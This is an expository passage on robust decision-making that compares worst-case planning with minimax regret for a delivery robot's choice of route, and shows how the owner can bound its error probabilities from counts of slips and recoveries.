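A worst-case planner ignores how well a strategy does under the other distributions in the set. Suppose again that ε is at most 0.02 and ρ at most 0.2, but the long route's extra time reduces the value of a delivery by half a percent. The long route's worst-case value falls from 0.984 to 0.979, about 0.001 below the short route's, so the robust choice is now the short route. But if the errors are independent and ε is 0.02, the long route is worth 0.993 and the short one 0.98.

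Parilina and Zaccour suggest *minimax regret* as an alternative for future work. The *regret* of a choice is how much worse it does than the best choice for the same probabilities, and the planner minimises the largest possible regret. In this example, the long route's regret is largest, at 0.005, if the robot never errs. The short route's regret can reach 0.015 if the robot often slips but always recovers. Minimax regret therefore favours the long route.

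Both methods still depend on the limits. Without the time penalty, raising the limit on ρ from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the long route's worst case to 0.976, and the robust choice becomes the short route. An owner who widens the range to be safe can therefore end up choosing the more dangerous route.

The owner can get evidence for both limits at once by counting slips and recoveries, as in the earlier test of persistence. Suppose the robot slips 14 times in 350 trips on the long route and recovers every time. If trips are independent, the owner can be 95% confident that ρ is below 0.2 and 95% confident that ε is below 0.02. The owner can then be at least 90% confident that both limits hold, and therefore that the guarantee of 0.984 holds too.

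This is much less work than estimating a full error distribution, but the guarantee holds only while the error probabilities stay within the limits. If the wheels start to jam as they wear, ρ could rise above 0.2 without the owner noticing. The owner could fit a sensor that stops the robot when a wheel jams, but would then need evidence that the sensor works often enough to keep ρ below the limit.
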